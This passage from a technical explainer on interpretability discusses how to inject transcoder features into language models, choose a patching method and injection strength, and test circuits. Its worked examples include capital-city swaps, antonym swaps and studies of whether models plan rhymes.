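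Iterative patching also provides limited evidence about the original model, because the transcoder determines how later features respond inside the range. If the transcoder reaches the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original MLPs, iterative patching will reproduce the transcoder's mechanism. Finding an expected knock-on effect inside the range therefore partly checks the replacement model against itself. Constrained patching loses effects inside the range, but the original MLPs produce the effects after it. This makes constrained patching the better method for testing a circuit, and Ameisen and colleagues prefer it for that purpose. Iterative patching is more useful for exploring what the replacement model predicts.

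### What frozen attention hides

Both methods change what the MLPs write, but the researcher must also decide how attention may respond. Each attention head calculates how much weight to give earlier tokens when updating each token, then moves information according to those weights. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights from the original run, so an injected feature can change what information a head moves but not which tokens it attends to.

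If a researcher freezes attention in the capital swap, information about California travels from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence using the attention weights that the model computed for Texas. Those weights are probably close enough when both are US states. But freezing attention would leave out most of the effect of a feature that works mainly by attracting or redirecting attention.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) gives an extreme example of frozen attention hiding the effect of steering. The model was Ouro, a transformer that runs the same layers several times in a loop. On requests that required eight steps, it scored 0 out of 256 without steering and 251 with it. When the steered run used attention patterns from the unsteered run, the score fell back to 0. Copying only the steered attention patterns into an unsteered run gave 248. The experiment steered the model's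 internal state rather than injecting a dictionary feature, so it doesn't show how often feature injections have this problem.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover part of what frozen attention leaves out. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between two tokens is

score = x_q^T W_QK x_k

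where x_q is the residual stream at the token doing the attending (the query), x_k is the stream at the token it might attend to (the key), and W_QK is a matrix of the head's fixed weights. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. The contribution of one pair is

a_i × b_j × (f_i^T W_QK f_j)

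where a_i and b_j are the two activations and f_i and f_j are the corresponding feature vectors. A pair that includes an absent feature contributes nothing. Injecting that feature at the key token adds a term for every feature active at the query token, so the same injection may attract attention in one context and not in another. The final weight also depends on the scores of competing tokens, which is harder to trace back to particular features.

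Kamath and colleagues used this method on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The original attribution graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show why the model attended to that option. The new method identified heads that attend more to tokens with active "correct answer" features. To test this, they suppressed these features on option B and injected them into option A or option C, changing only how the relevant heads calculated attention. They report that the model's answer changed as they steered, consistent with the proposed mechanism. Standard constrained patching would have missed this effect because it holds attention patterns fixed.

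Freezing attention can also make a change's effect look larger than it would be in the intact model. In a prompt that repeats the name "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of the heads to stop the model from copying "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending to the name, which freezing prevents.

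One drawback of the extension is that the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, because Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted in an August 2025 review that nobody had yet reproduced the method on open models. By April 2026, the interpretability website Neuronpedia could generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. These graphs use a related method from the research group OpenMOSS. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead traces the signals behind each attention decision in the original model, without a replacement model.

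These methods help a researcher judge whether attention matters for a particular circuit. The simplest check is to run the injection twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free. If the results agree, freezing attention probably doesn't matter. If only the free run succeeds, the effect depends on attention, and a circuit that leaves attention out is incomplete.

### Effects that are guaranteed in advance

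With attention frozen, part of the outcome is simple arithmetic. Injecting a feature s at activation a_new changes the preactivation of a later feature t by

a_new × w_(s→t)

where w_(s→t) is the fixed weight between them. Suppose "say Sacramento" has a preactivation of −1 and a threshold of 1, and its weight from "California" is 0.3. Injecting "California" at 10 adds 3, which raises the preactivation to 2 and switches "say Sacramento" on. A researcher could have calculated this without running the model.

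Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effect is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the layer where the target feature reads the residual stream. If the range ends earlier, the MLPs in between can respond and alter the result somewhat. The effects further along the pathway, including the final word, are the real test of the hypothesis. They may fail to appear because previously inactive features can activate and dampen the disturbance.

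Even the final word isn't always a fair test of a circuit. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" features have direct edges to the output "basketball" that bypass all later features. Injecting features like these into another prompt could raise the score for "basketball" even if the rest of the circuit did nothing. A researcher can measure this direct contribution by holding all the MLP outputs fixed as well as the attention patterns, so that no later feature can respond. Any further rise under ordinary constrained patching must come through later MLPs, and only that rise supports the claim that "basketball" features, or "say Sacramento" in the capital circuit, pass the signal on.

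### Running an injection in circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

The public library circuit-tracer makes absent features easy to inject because it can set any feature to any value on any prompt, even if the researcher hasn't computed a graph. It returns the new transcoder feature activations along with the model's new output, so the researcher can check the intermediate steps. The package description by Hanna and colleagues lists transcoders for models as large as Gemma 3 27B.

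Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default, with constrained patching and a version limited to direct effects as options, so running the standard command does not repeat the kind of test that Ameisen and colleagues used to validate their graphs. The paper that introduces the library also doesn't specify whether attention stays frozen during an intervention. Researchers should set this explicitly where they can and report it, because otherwise two runs with the same features and activations could test different things.

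Neuronpedia lets users inject features without programming. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrates this on the Dallas prompt. The user clicks a button to add a feature that isn't in the graph, searches for "California", picks a feature and a token position, and sets the strength. The model then answers "Sacramento". When Lin suppressed the "Texas" features without adding California, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. The contrast suggests that the added feature determined which capital replaced "Austin".

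Lin advises users to choose features from later layers. This makes sense for changing the answer, but it weakens the test of a circuit because a late feature has fewer layers between it and the output, so more of its effect is likely to be direct. It is also unclear from the demonstration how Neuronpedia handles attention during steering. The demonstration is a quick way to find out whether a feature can change the answer. To find out how the change happens, a researcher should repeat the injection with constrained patching, end the patching range before the features that are supposed to respond, and measure those features as well as the answer.

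## Choosing the injection strength

The researcher must choose a_new, the activation that the injection formula gives the absent feature. The feature's natural activation, meaning its value on the source prompt, is often too weak to change the answer, though it is the obvious choice because the model reaches it without intervention. Hanna and colleagues set the "California" features to ten times their natural activation in the capital swap. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know what the factor measures and why the natural activation wasn't enough.

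### Units of strength

Injection software takes a raw activation value, but the scale of that value depends on the feature dictionary. Halving a feature's activations and doubling its decoder vector would leave its output unchanged. The 5.0 in Hanna and colleagues' sample instruction therefore can't be compared directly with the +500 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used on Qwen. Researchers deal with this by dividing the activation, or the vector it produces, by a reference value.

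Suppose a "California" feature has an activation of 3 on the Oakland prompt and never exceeds 12 on a large sample of text. A researcher injects it at 30. The feature's decoder vector has length (norm) 1, and the residual stream at that layer has length 100.

| Unit | Strength | What it makes comparable |
|---|---|---|
| multiple of the source-prompt activation | 30/3 = 10× | the injection and one natural use of the feature |
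| multiple of the maximum on a dataset | 30/12 = 2.5× | the injection and the feature's observed range |
| fraction of the residual stream's norm | 30/100 = 0.3 | disturbances from different features, layers or random directions |

The source-prompt multiple suits circuit tests because 1× is the feature's activation during the step under study. Multiplying every feature in a supernode by the same factor also keeps their activations in the same proportions as on the source prompt. But the multiple can be misleading if the source activation is unusually small. If the feature's activation on the Oakland prompt were only 0.5, 10× would be 5, well within its normal range. Ameisen and colleagues also find that weak activations are often polysemantic, which makes them harder to interpret.

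The token at which the researcher reads the source activation can also matter. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the injection procedure fixed in three open models and varied only the text and token positions that supplied the steering vector. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that requested a behaviour, before any answer, had an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for vectors averaged over an answer that already showed the behaviour. Most of these vectors did not come from dictionary features, so the figures may not apply to feature injection. Still, a researcher who reports a strength of "10×" should give the source token as well as the source prompt.

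Researchers can measure injection strength in multiples of the feature's maximum activation in a dataset. Anthropic did this for Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which steering one feature led the model to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. With this unit, researchers can tell whether an injected value exceeds every value they have observed. However, the maximum is a single extreme value, and it tends to rise as they sample more text. An injection below the maximum can still produce an unnatural state, because the feature may never occur together with the others on the target prompt.

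Random directions have no natural activation, so norm-matched controls need a strength expressed as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. This measure also accounts for the stream's growth across layers. A vector of length 30 is 30 per cent of a stream of length 100 but only 10 per cent of a later stream of length 300. Ameisen and colleagues used this kind of scaling to compare how different replacement models respond to perturbations, adjusting each perturbation at layer 5 so that it changed layer 6 by a constant proportion of its magnitude.

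Vectors of the same length can have different effects. Ameisen and colleagues point out that random directions may fall into relatively inactive dimensions, while the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions its encoders read. A random vector of matching length may therefore be too weak a control.

For a supernode, the researcher has to add the vectors before measuring the length of the sum. Ten decoder vectors of length 1, each at an activation of 4, produce a disturbance of length 40 if they point the same way, but only about 12.6 if they are at right angles to one another. Reporting all three units is easy and rules out most misunderstandings.

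### Swapping antonyms for synonyms in three languages

Besides replacing "small" with "hot", Lindsey and colleagues ran a second swap on the same antonym questions in English, French and Chinese. For the second swap, they report both the strength they used and the strength at which the answer changed. In the middle layers, at the final token, they found a group of features that become active just before the model gives an antonym. They found a similar group of synonym features at the same depth by running an English prompt that asks for a synonym of "small".

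In each of three languages, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the antonym features and injected the synonym features. When they injected the synonym features at six times their activation on the English synonym prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. The "say large" features later in the circuit weakened, while earlier features stayed the same. They call 6× an unnatural strength. The swap began to work at about 4× in every language.

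This agreement is informative because the source activations all came from the English prompt, so 4× is the same absolute activation in every language. If the injection worked by directly promoting particular words, the required strength would probably vary, since the three synonyms are different tokens with different starting probabilities. We would expect similar thresholds if the features act on a step that the three languages share. However, the evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one adjective and the thresholds are approximate.

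Injecting synonym features does more than inhibit antonym features. If inhibition were the only effect, the decoder vectors of the two sets of features should point in opposite directions, giving clearly negative inner products. Lindsey and colleagues checked these inner products and found that the lowest was only slightly negative.

A swap also has two strengths, one for the inhibition and one for the injection. Stronger inhibition of "antonym" might reduce the amount of "synonym" needed, so the 4× figure applies only to the inhibition strength used with it. Researchers should report both strengths.

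### Why the natural strength is often too weak

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They often have to inject absent features at well above their typical activations, and often have to clamp active features to negative values to change an answer. They suspect their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features play exactly the role the graph gives them.

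An injection can miss part of a mechanism, so the researcher injects less than the model had on the source prompt. The dictionary doesn't reconstruct everything the MLPs write, and a simplified circuit leaves out many of the features the dictionary does contain. Constrained patching also writes a feature's output only up to the last layer of the range.

For example, suppose a downstream feature turns on when its input exceeds 5 units. On the source prompt it receives 6 units. The identified features supply 2 of them, with a combined activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5. Features that the dictionary missed supply the rest, but they supply nothing on the target prompt. Injecting the identified features at their natural activation therefore provides only 2 units, so the downstream feature stays off. They provide more than 5 units only if their combined activation exceeds 10, 2.5 times its natural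 value.

More generally, the required multiple k is

k > (θ − r) / c

where θ is the downstream feature's threshold, c is the input it gets from the injected features at natural strength, and r is the input it gets from everything else on the target prompt. Small changes in the circumstances can have a large effect on k:

| Situation, with θ = 5 | c | r | Required multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| the example above | 2 | 0 | over 2.5× |
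| the patching range captures only half of the features' effect | 1 | 0 | over 5× |
| a rival feature on the target prompt subtracts 2 units | 2 | −2 | over 3.5× |
| the researcher also finds and injects features for 2 of the 4 missing units | 4 | 0 | over 1.25× |

A high multiple is therefore compatible with a correct circuit, and researchers shouldn't rank supernodes by their effects at one fixed multiple. In the acronym circuit that ends in "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found that setting the "say _A" supernode to −1 times its value had only a minor effect on the answer, while −5 times had a visible effect. They attribute the difference partly to size, since this supernode has one feature and the corresponding one for D has six.

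Missing input may not be the only cause. Previously inactive features may also turn on and dampen the injection. In that case, a stronger injection overpowers the model's own correction, and the result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves without intervention.

High strengths also make the prediction less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point and becomes less accurate further away. An injection at ten times the natural value may take the model well outside the region where the attribution graph predicts its behavior well.

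### Compensation or a forced answer

A less favourable explanation of a high multiple is that the injection forces the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. The route could be a hidden pathway, inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind, or a stray weight. Suppose the "California" features have a combined activation of 4 on the source prompt and a stray weight of 0.1 to the output "Sacramento". At natural strength, they add 0.4 to its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. At 10×, they add 4, which multiplies the odds of "Sacramento" by about 55. The answer could therefore change even if the circuit for looking up capitals played no part.

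If high strength only makes up for missing input, the required multiple should fall as the researcher supplies more of the mechanism. In the table above, it fell from 2.5× to 1.25× once the researcher found features for half of the missing input. As a more drastic test, the researcher could also inject the difference between the two prompts' error terms, which contain whatever the dictionary missed. An injection close to natural strength should then be enough. The researcher would have to do this only in layers before the model has computed the answer, because later error terms might contain the answer itself. If the required multiple stays at 10× no matter what the researcher adds, missing input is probably not the reason it is high.

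Measuring intermediate features provides a more direct test. In the example, the downstream feature turns on at 2.5× and receives its natural input of 6 units at 3×, so the answer should change around these strengths. If the answer changes while the downstream feature is still off, the injection must have affected it by another route. If the answer changes only when the downstream feature is at several times its natural activation, the later part of the circuit also needs unnaturally strong input.

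The researcher can then inject "California" while clamping the "say Sacramento" features to zero, which blocks the proposed route. If the model goes back to "Austin", the injection depended on those features. If it still outputs "Sacramento", either the injection bypasses them or the researcher has missed similar features with the same effect. This test is more demanding than measuring whether the features turn on, because a feature can turn on without contributing to the answer.

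It also helps to check which prompts the injection affects. In a May 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers compare two features related to the word "green". The first feature's connections to later features mostly concern green as a hexadecimal colour code, although the tokens it promotes directly are almost all versions of "green", which suggests that it could affect any answer about that colour. The second connects to features for naming colours across languages, including one for saying "green". The researchers reasoned that only the second could change the answer to a question about the colour of grass. When they asked for the hexadecimal value of green and steered the first feature negatively, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

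That experiment suppressed a feature, but the same reasoning applies to injection. If an injection works through the model's own connections, moderate strengths should be enough on prompts where those connections matter, and other prompts should need much higher strengths. If "California" at 10× produces "Sacramento" just as readily in a sentence that has nothing to do with capitals, the injection is probably forcing the word. Both effects may contribute, with the model's own connections dominating at low strength and forcing dominating at high strength, so a test at a single strength can't separate them.

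### Measuring a strength–response curve

A strength–response curve shows how the model's behaviour changes with injection strength. The range should include zero and 1× and continue until the output breaks down. In a swap, zero means inhibition without injection, not the unmodified model. Steps of equal ratio, such as 0.5×, 1×, 2×, 4×, 8× and 16×, cover the range efficiently. At each strength, the researcher should record the predicted answer, the original answer and the activations of the intermediate features.

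The curve begins with the onset, the strength at which the predicted answer overtakes the original. Probabilities can make this look more abrupt than it is. Suppose the original answer leads the new one by 8 logits, and each multiple of the source activation narrows the gap by 2. Ignoring all other answers, the probability of the new one is:

| Strength | 0 | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
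| logit difference | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| probability of the new answer | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

A plot of probabilities shows almost no change below 3×, even though each step in strength changes the logits by the same amount. Researchers should therefore also plot the logit difference, which can reveal a small effect in the predicted direction at 1×. That effect may be better evidence about the model's normal behaviour than a changed answer at 6×.

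The shape of the logit curve also helps identify the signal's route. A straight line that starts at zero suggests a direct effect on the output. If the signal has to pass through a feature with a threshold, as in the 2.5× example, the curve should stay flat until that feature turns on and then rise. But a supernode contains features with different thresholds, which would smooth out the bend, so the intermediate activations are still needed to identify the route.

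The model may keep giving the predicted answer as the strength increases past the onset. The wider this plateau, the less the result depends on tuning the strength. An answer that lasts from 4× to 40× is far more convincing than one that appears at 4× and is gone by 5×.

Circuit tests often miss the breakdown because they examine only the next token. A model can produce "Sacramento" and then repeat it indefinitely, as Gemma repeated "hair" in Arad and colleagues' experiment. Letting the model continue for a few sentences would expose this. Ye and colleagues counted an output as a success only if a judge model found that it showed the target behaviour and was normal, readable text.

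Samples of the text are worth publishing alongside any score, so that readers can judge where the text starts to get worse. The appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's completions of a sentence about a nurse by steering factor, for a feature related to awareness of gender bias. Problems may also be measurable inside the model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) investigates whether internal signals can diagnose how reliable steering is. One of its measures is based on entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few.

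Controls should be tested across the same range of strengths as the feature of interest, measured as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. Testing a control at only one strength leaves open the possibility that an unrelated feature would produce the predicted answer at a slightly higher one. If injecting "California" produces "Sacramento" at a tenth of the norm, and no control does so at any strength before the text breaks down, this objection no longer applies.

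Averaging over prompts can distort the curve. If half the prompts change at 2× and half at 8×, the average stays at 50 per cent between those strengths, even though no prompt has its onset there. Listing each prompt's onset avoids the problem.

Choosing the best point on the curve introduces the same bias as choosing the best range of layers. Ye and colleagues searched over layers and strengths and kept the highest score for each kind of source activation. They present this score as a measure of steering potential, which is reasonable for comparing methods. But before the result can count as evidence for a circuit, the chosen strength needs testing on fresh prompts, just as a chosen range of layers does.

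### A narrow useful range in concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) shows how narrow the useful range of strengths can be. The researchers injected concepts into Claude models and tested whether the models could report them. For each of 50 random words, they recorded the residual stream just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average over other words. They injected this difference rather than a dictionary feature. A strength of 1 adds the difference once, so the unit is similar to a multiple of the source-prompt activation.

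The model was told in the prompt that researchers might inject thoughts, and was asked whether it detected one. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the answer. An answer counted as successful only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 was best at reporting injected thoughts when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through its layers, at strengths of 2 and 4, but it still succeeded in only about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes are unlikely to be guesses. The best strength varied by concept.

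The researchers scaled random vectors to match the norms of the concept vectors. The model detected no random vectors below strength 8, and at that strength it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. Concept vectors may therefore outperform random ones partly because the model is more sensitive to certain directions, and not because of what the concepts mean.

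In another control, the injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answered "no". At high strengths, though not at strength 2, its answers became incoherent and were neither "yes" nor "no". The model also mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength increased, so a researcher who counted only mentions would have chosen a higher strength than one who also required a correct report.

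The best layer also changed with the task. In a different experiment, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called the word an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intentional if the researchers had injected the matching concept before the word appeared. This worked best slightly over halfway through the layers. Injecting at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no such effect.

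These results also suggest that features missing from the dictionary are not the only reason natural strengths tend to be too weak. A concept vector is a raw difference between activations, so it includes whatever a dictionary would miss at that layer. A strength of 1 should then have been enough, but strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. One reason may be that the researchers injected at a single layer. Another is that the model had to detect something out of the ordinary, which may require an unusually strong signal. The range of effective strengths for a circuit such as the capital swap could be wider or lie elsewhere, so researchers have to measure it for each circuit.

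## Choosing the position and repeating the result: planned rhymes

An injection acts at a particular token, and the choice of token can test a hypothesis when two accounts of the same behaviour disagree about where in the text the model settles on its answer. Rhyming couplets are the best-studied case. A model writing the second line might pick the rhyme word only when it reaches the end of the line, which researchers call improvisation. Or it might choose the word before it starts the line and write towards it, which they call planning. An injected rhyme word should work late in the line if the model improvises, and before the line begins if it plans.

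### A rhyme word active at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline, the token that marks the line break, although the researchers had expected to find improvisation. Features on the word "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, and these activate features on the newline for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features then promote "say 'rabbit'" features at the end of the second line.

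The researchers replaced the "rabbit" and "habit" features with the "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. The probability of a different last word changed only when they made the swap at the newline.

Injecting the "green" feature at other tokens failed, even just before the last word, where it should have worked best if it simply raised the probability of the word "green". Its effect at the newline therefore probably depends on later processing that retrieves a rhyme from that position.

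However, the sweep covers only one poem. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline, so the swap had nothing to inhibit at other tokens. Injecting "green" alone at each position would show how much of the difference between positions comes from the injection.

### Rewriting the whole line

To show that the model writes towards a particular last word, an intervention has to change the words leading up to it as well as the last word itself. Researchers therefore distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words before that later word.

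Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the planned word affects both the ending of the line and the words leading up to it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which suit an ending such as "like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different construction that led to "habit". They also let the model rewrite the entire line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment, and the line's structure changed to fit the new ending.

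They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line about boxes of books that ends in "delight", the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." The line makes sense but does not rhyme, so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme.

The 70 per cent figure probably covers 50 lines, one for each word in each poem, because 70 per cent of 25 is not a whole number. If those lines are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 56 to 81 per cent. The scoring may have been lenient, because one line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

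The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the dictionary may lack the relevant features or that the model may not always plan. If that proportion also held for the 25 sampled poems, some of the successful injections must have been in poems with no detectable plan. An injected plan can work at a position where the model would not normally form one, so the 70 per cent figure does not measure how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

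### Small models: the effect moves to the last token

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the position sweep on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around". The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million when the intervention was made at any token but the last, and rose to 0.457 when it was made at the last token.

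The April version of the paper presented this as a replication of Anthropic's result. According to a July correction, the effective token was the last one in the prompt, right before the model's next word, not the newline. An injection would work only there if the model were improvising the rhyme rather than planning it.

Jacopin's paper compares its figure of 70 per cent for Gemma with Anthropic's 70 per cent, but the two figures measure different things and match by coincidence. Anthropic's is how often the line ended in the injected word. Jacopin's is the share of combinations of prompt and injected feature (95 of 136) in which the effect peaked at the last token, however small it was. The injected word reached a probability of 0.1 in only 9 of the 136 combinations.

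A larger follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Each combination had a single effective position, which was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Only two combinations reached probabilities high enough to change the text (0.48 and 0.85).

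Controls showed that the location of the peak is not specific to rhyme. Random features injected into Gemma also had their largest effect at the last token, where each promoted its own top word. But none of them raised that word's probability above 0.003 in Gemma or Llama, so only the size of the rhyme features' effect is meaningful, not its position.

These prompts ended just before the rhyme word, so the model had no line left to plan. Jacopin ran another test in which the prompt stopped at the newline and the model wrote the whole fourth line. With "around" injected at the newline, Gemma began the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none at baseline, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

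Lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of them merely repeated the injected word or followed its sound. When Jacopin counted only lines that did not contain the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but none of the six ways of counting showed a convincing shift to the new rhyme.

The choice of features could also explain the failure. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin instead searched for features whose decoder vectors match a rhyming word, which favours features that push the model to output that word immediately. The selected features were also inactive at the last token, so "suppressing" them there added the negative of their decoder vectors without removing anything the model had computed.

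To avoid depending on features, Jacopin also used activation patching, which replaces the model's internal state at a token with its state from another prompt. The two prompts were poems that differed only in the word that set the rhyme. Replacing the newline's state at every layer of Gemma 2 2B gave the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The states differed between the two poems, so the newline carried some information about the preceding word, but the model barely used it for the rhyme. The patching result is much better evidence than the failed injections that Gemma 2 2B has no plan at the newline.

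### Larger models and the last word of the first line

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that needs no feature dictionary. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ick", and subtracted that average from the average for another rhyme, such as "-ain". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at a single token. The study covered 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and 20 pairs of rhymes, with 1,000 sampled couplets for each pair.

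Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

They also tried a method closer to Anthropic's feature injection in Gemma 2 9B, using sparse autoencoder features for words that rhyme with "night" and "deep". The first line ended in "weep", and they added the difference between the two features' decoder vectors at the newline. The second line ended in the "night" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. Specific words were harder to inject than sounds. Steering towards "light" or "night" changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

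Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether models use the rhyme information at the newline or merely contain it. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to predict the coming rhyme word. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line, so the information was available at the newline in all three families.

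They then patched in the state from a prompt with a different rhyme. For example, a first line ending in "fright" received the state from the same line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one token:

| Model | Last word of first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
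| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B showed a substantial effect of the newline on the rhyme. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word's influence fell sharply around layer 30 while the newline's rose, peaking at 63 per cent at layer 33. They traced the transfer to five attention heads, which together recovered about 90 per cent of the peak effect. In the other models, a researcher using only probes would have wrongly concluded that the newline controls the rhyme.

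*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* returned to transcoder features, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of a couplet's second line, the larger models attend to the end of the first line and retrieve features for its rhyming sound. The researchers multiplied these features by −3 and injected features from a couplet with a different rhyme, set to seven times their natural activation. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. They rhyme correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention, so the injection worked fairly well.

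### Why the studies disagree

Some of these results differ because the models themselves differ. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui used different methods, but both found that intervening at the newline had an effect in Gemma 3 27B and not in Qwen3 or Llama. Size alone cannot explain this, since the newline matters in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 70B. Tokenization may contribute, because Qwen and Llama combine the comma and line break into one token while Gemma keeps them separate. But Gemma 3 12B tokenizes them the same way as the 27B model and shows no newline effect.

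Other differences come from what is injected. In Ma and Rui's smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in 59 per cent of samples. Jacopin's sweep of a Llama model of the same size found no effect at any token before the end of the prompt. This is probably because patching transfers everything the model has computed about the word, including its sound, whereas Jacopin injected a feature that mainly promotes a particular word. A sweep therefore tests a feature and a position together, so if a "say 'around'" feature has no effect at an earlier token, a feature for the "-ound" sound might still work there.

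The same caution applies to Anthropic's sweep. Injecting the "green" feature at the word "it" had no effect, but the graph shows that features on "it" activate features for the rhyming sound. Injecting a different sound there might well have changed the ending. The sweep shows where a planned word has an effect, but the model may use information about the rhyme at other tokens.

The two studies disagree about backward planning mostly because they measure it differently. Maar and colleagues report it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds little of it in Qwen models, even at 14 billion. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. They counted it as backward planning if the remaining words led to the planned rhyme more often than chance. The Qwen study kept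 the first line and kept steering towards the new rhyme. It compared how often the model produced that rhyme after the original words and after the rewritten ones, and found no clear difference.

Maar and colleagues' test can detect an adjustment made very late in the line. In one of their examples, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain", but "rain" is a natural choice after "sun and" even without a first line to rhyme with. The Qwen study also found features in its larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Both studies' results are therefore compatible with models that plan a few words ahead but do not organise a whole line around its ending. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans more extensively comes mainly from the rewritten lines in Anthropic's experiments, and nobody has scored those lines with either measure.

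### How many prompts to sample

Jacopin's first version of the whole-line test used one prompt and 20 lines per condition. With a baseline near zero, it could not reliably detect a success rate below 40 per cent. The final version used up to 720 lines per condition and could detect rates as low as 1.3 to 6.1 per cent, depending on the model and transcoder. It was sensitive enough to rule out an effect near Anthropic's 70 per cent in these small models.

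Taking more samples from the same prompts does not make up for having few prompts. Ma and Rui took 20 samples from each of five pairs of prompts, and at the newline's best layer the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. They therefore resampled whole pairs to calculate their confidence interval, which was 48 to 78 per cent. Treating the 100 samples as independent would have given about 53 to 72 per cent and made the result look more certain than it was.

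The sweep also needs repeating across prompts. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the injection worked on 25 poems, but showed on only one poem that it worked at no other position. A stronger design would sweep every poem, inject random features in the same way, and report the probability of the new ending at each position. It should also let the model write the whole line, because it is easy to mistake a change in the next word for a change of plan.

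### Testing what a position normally does

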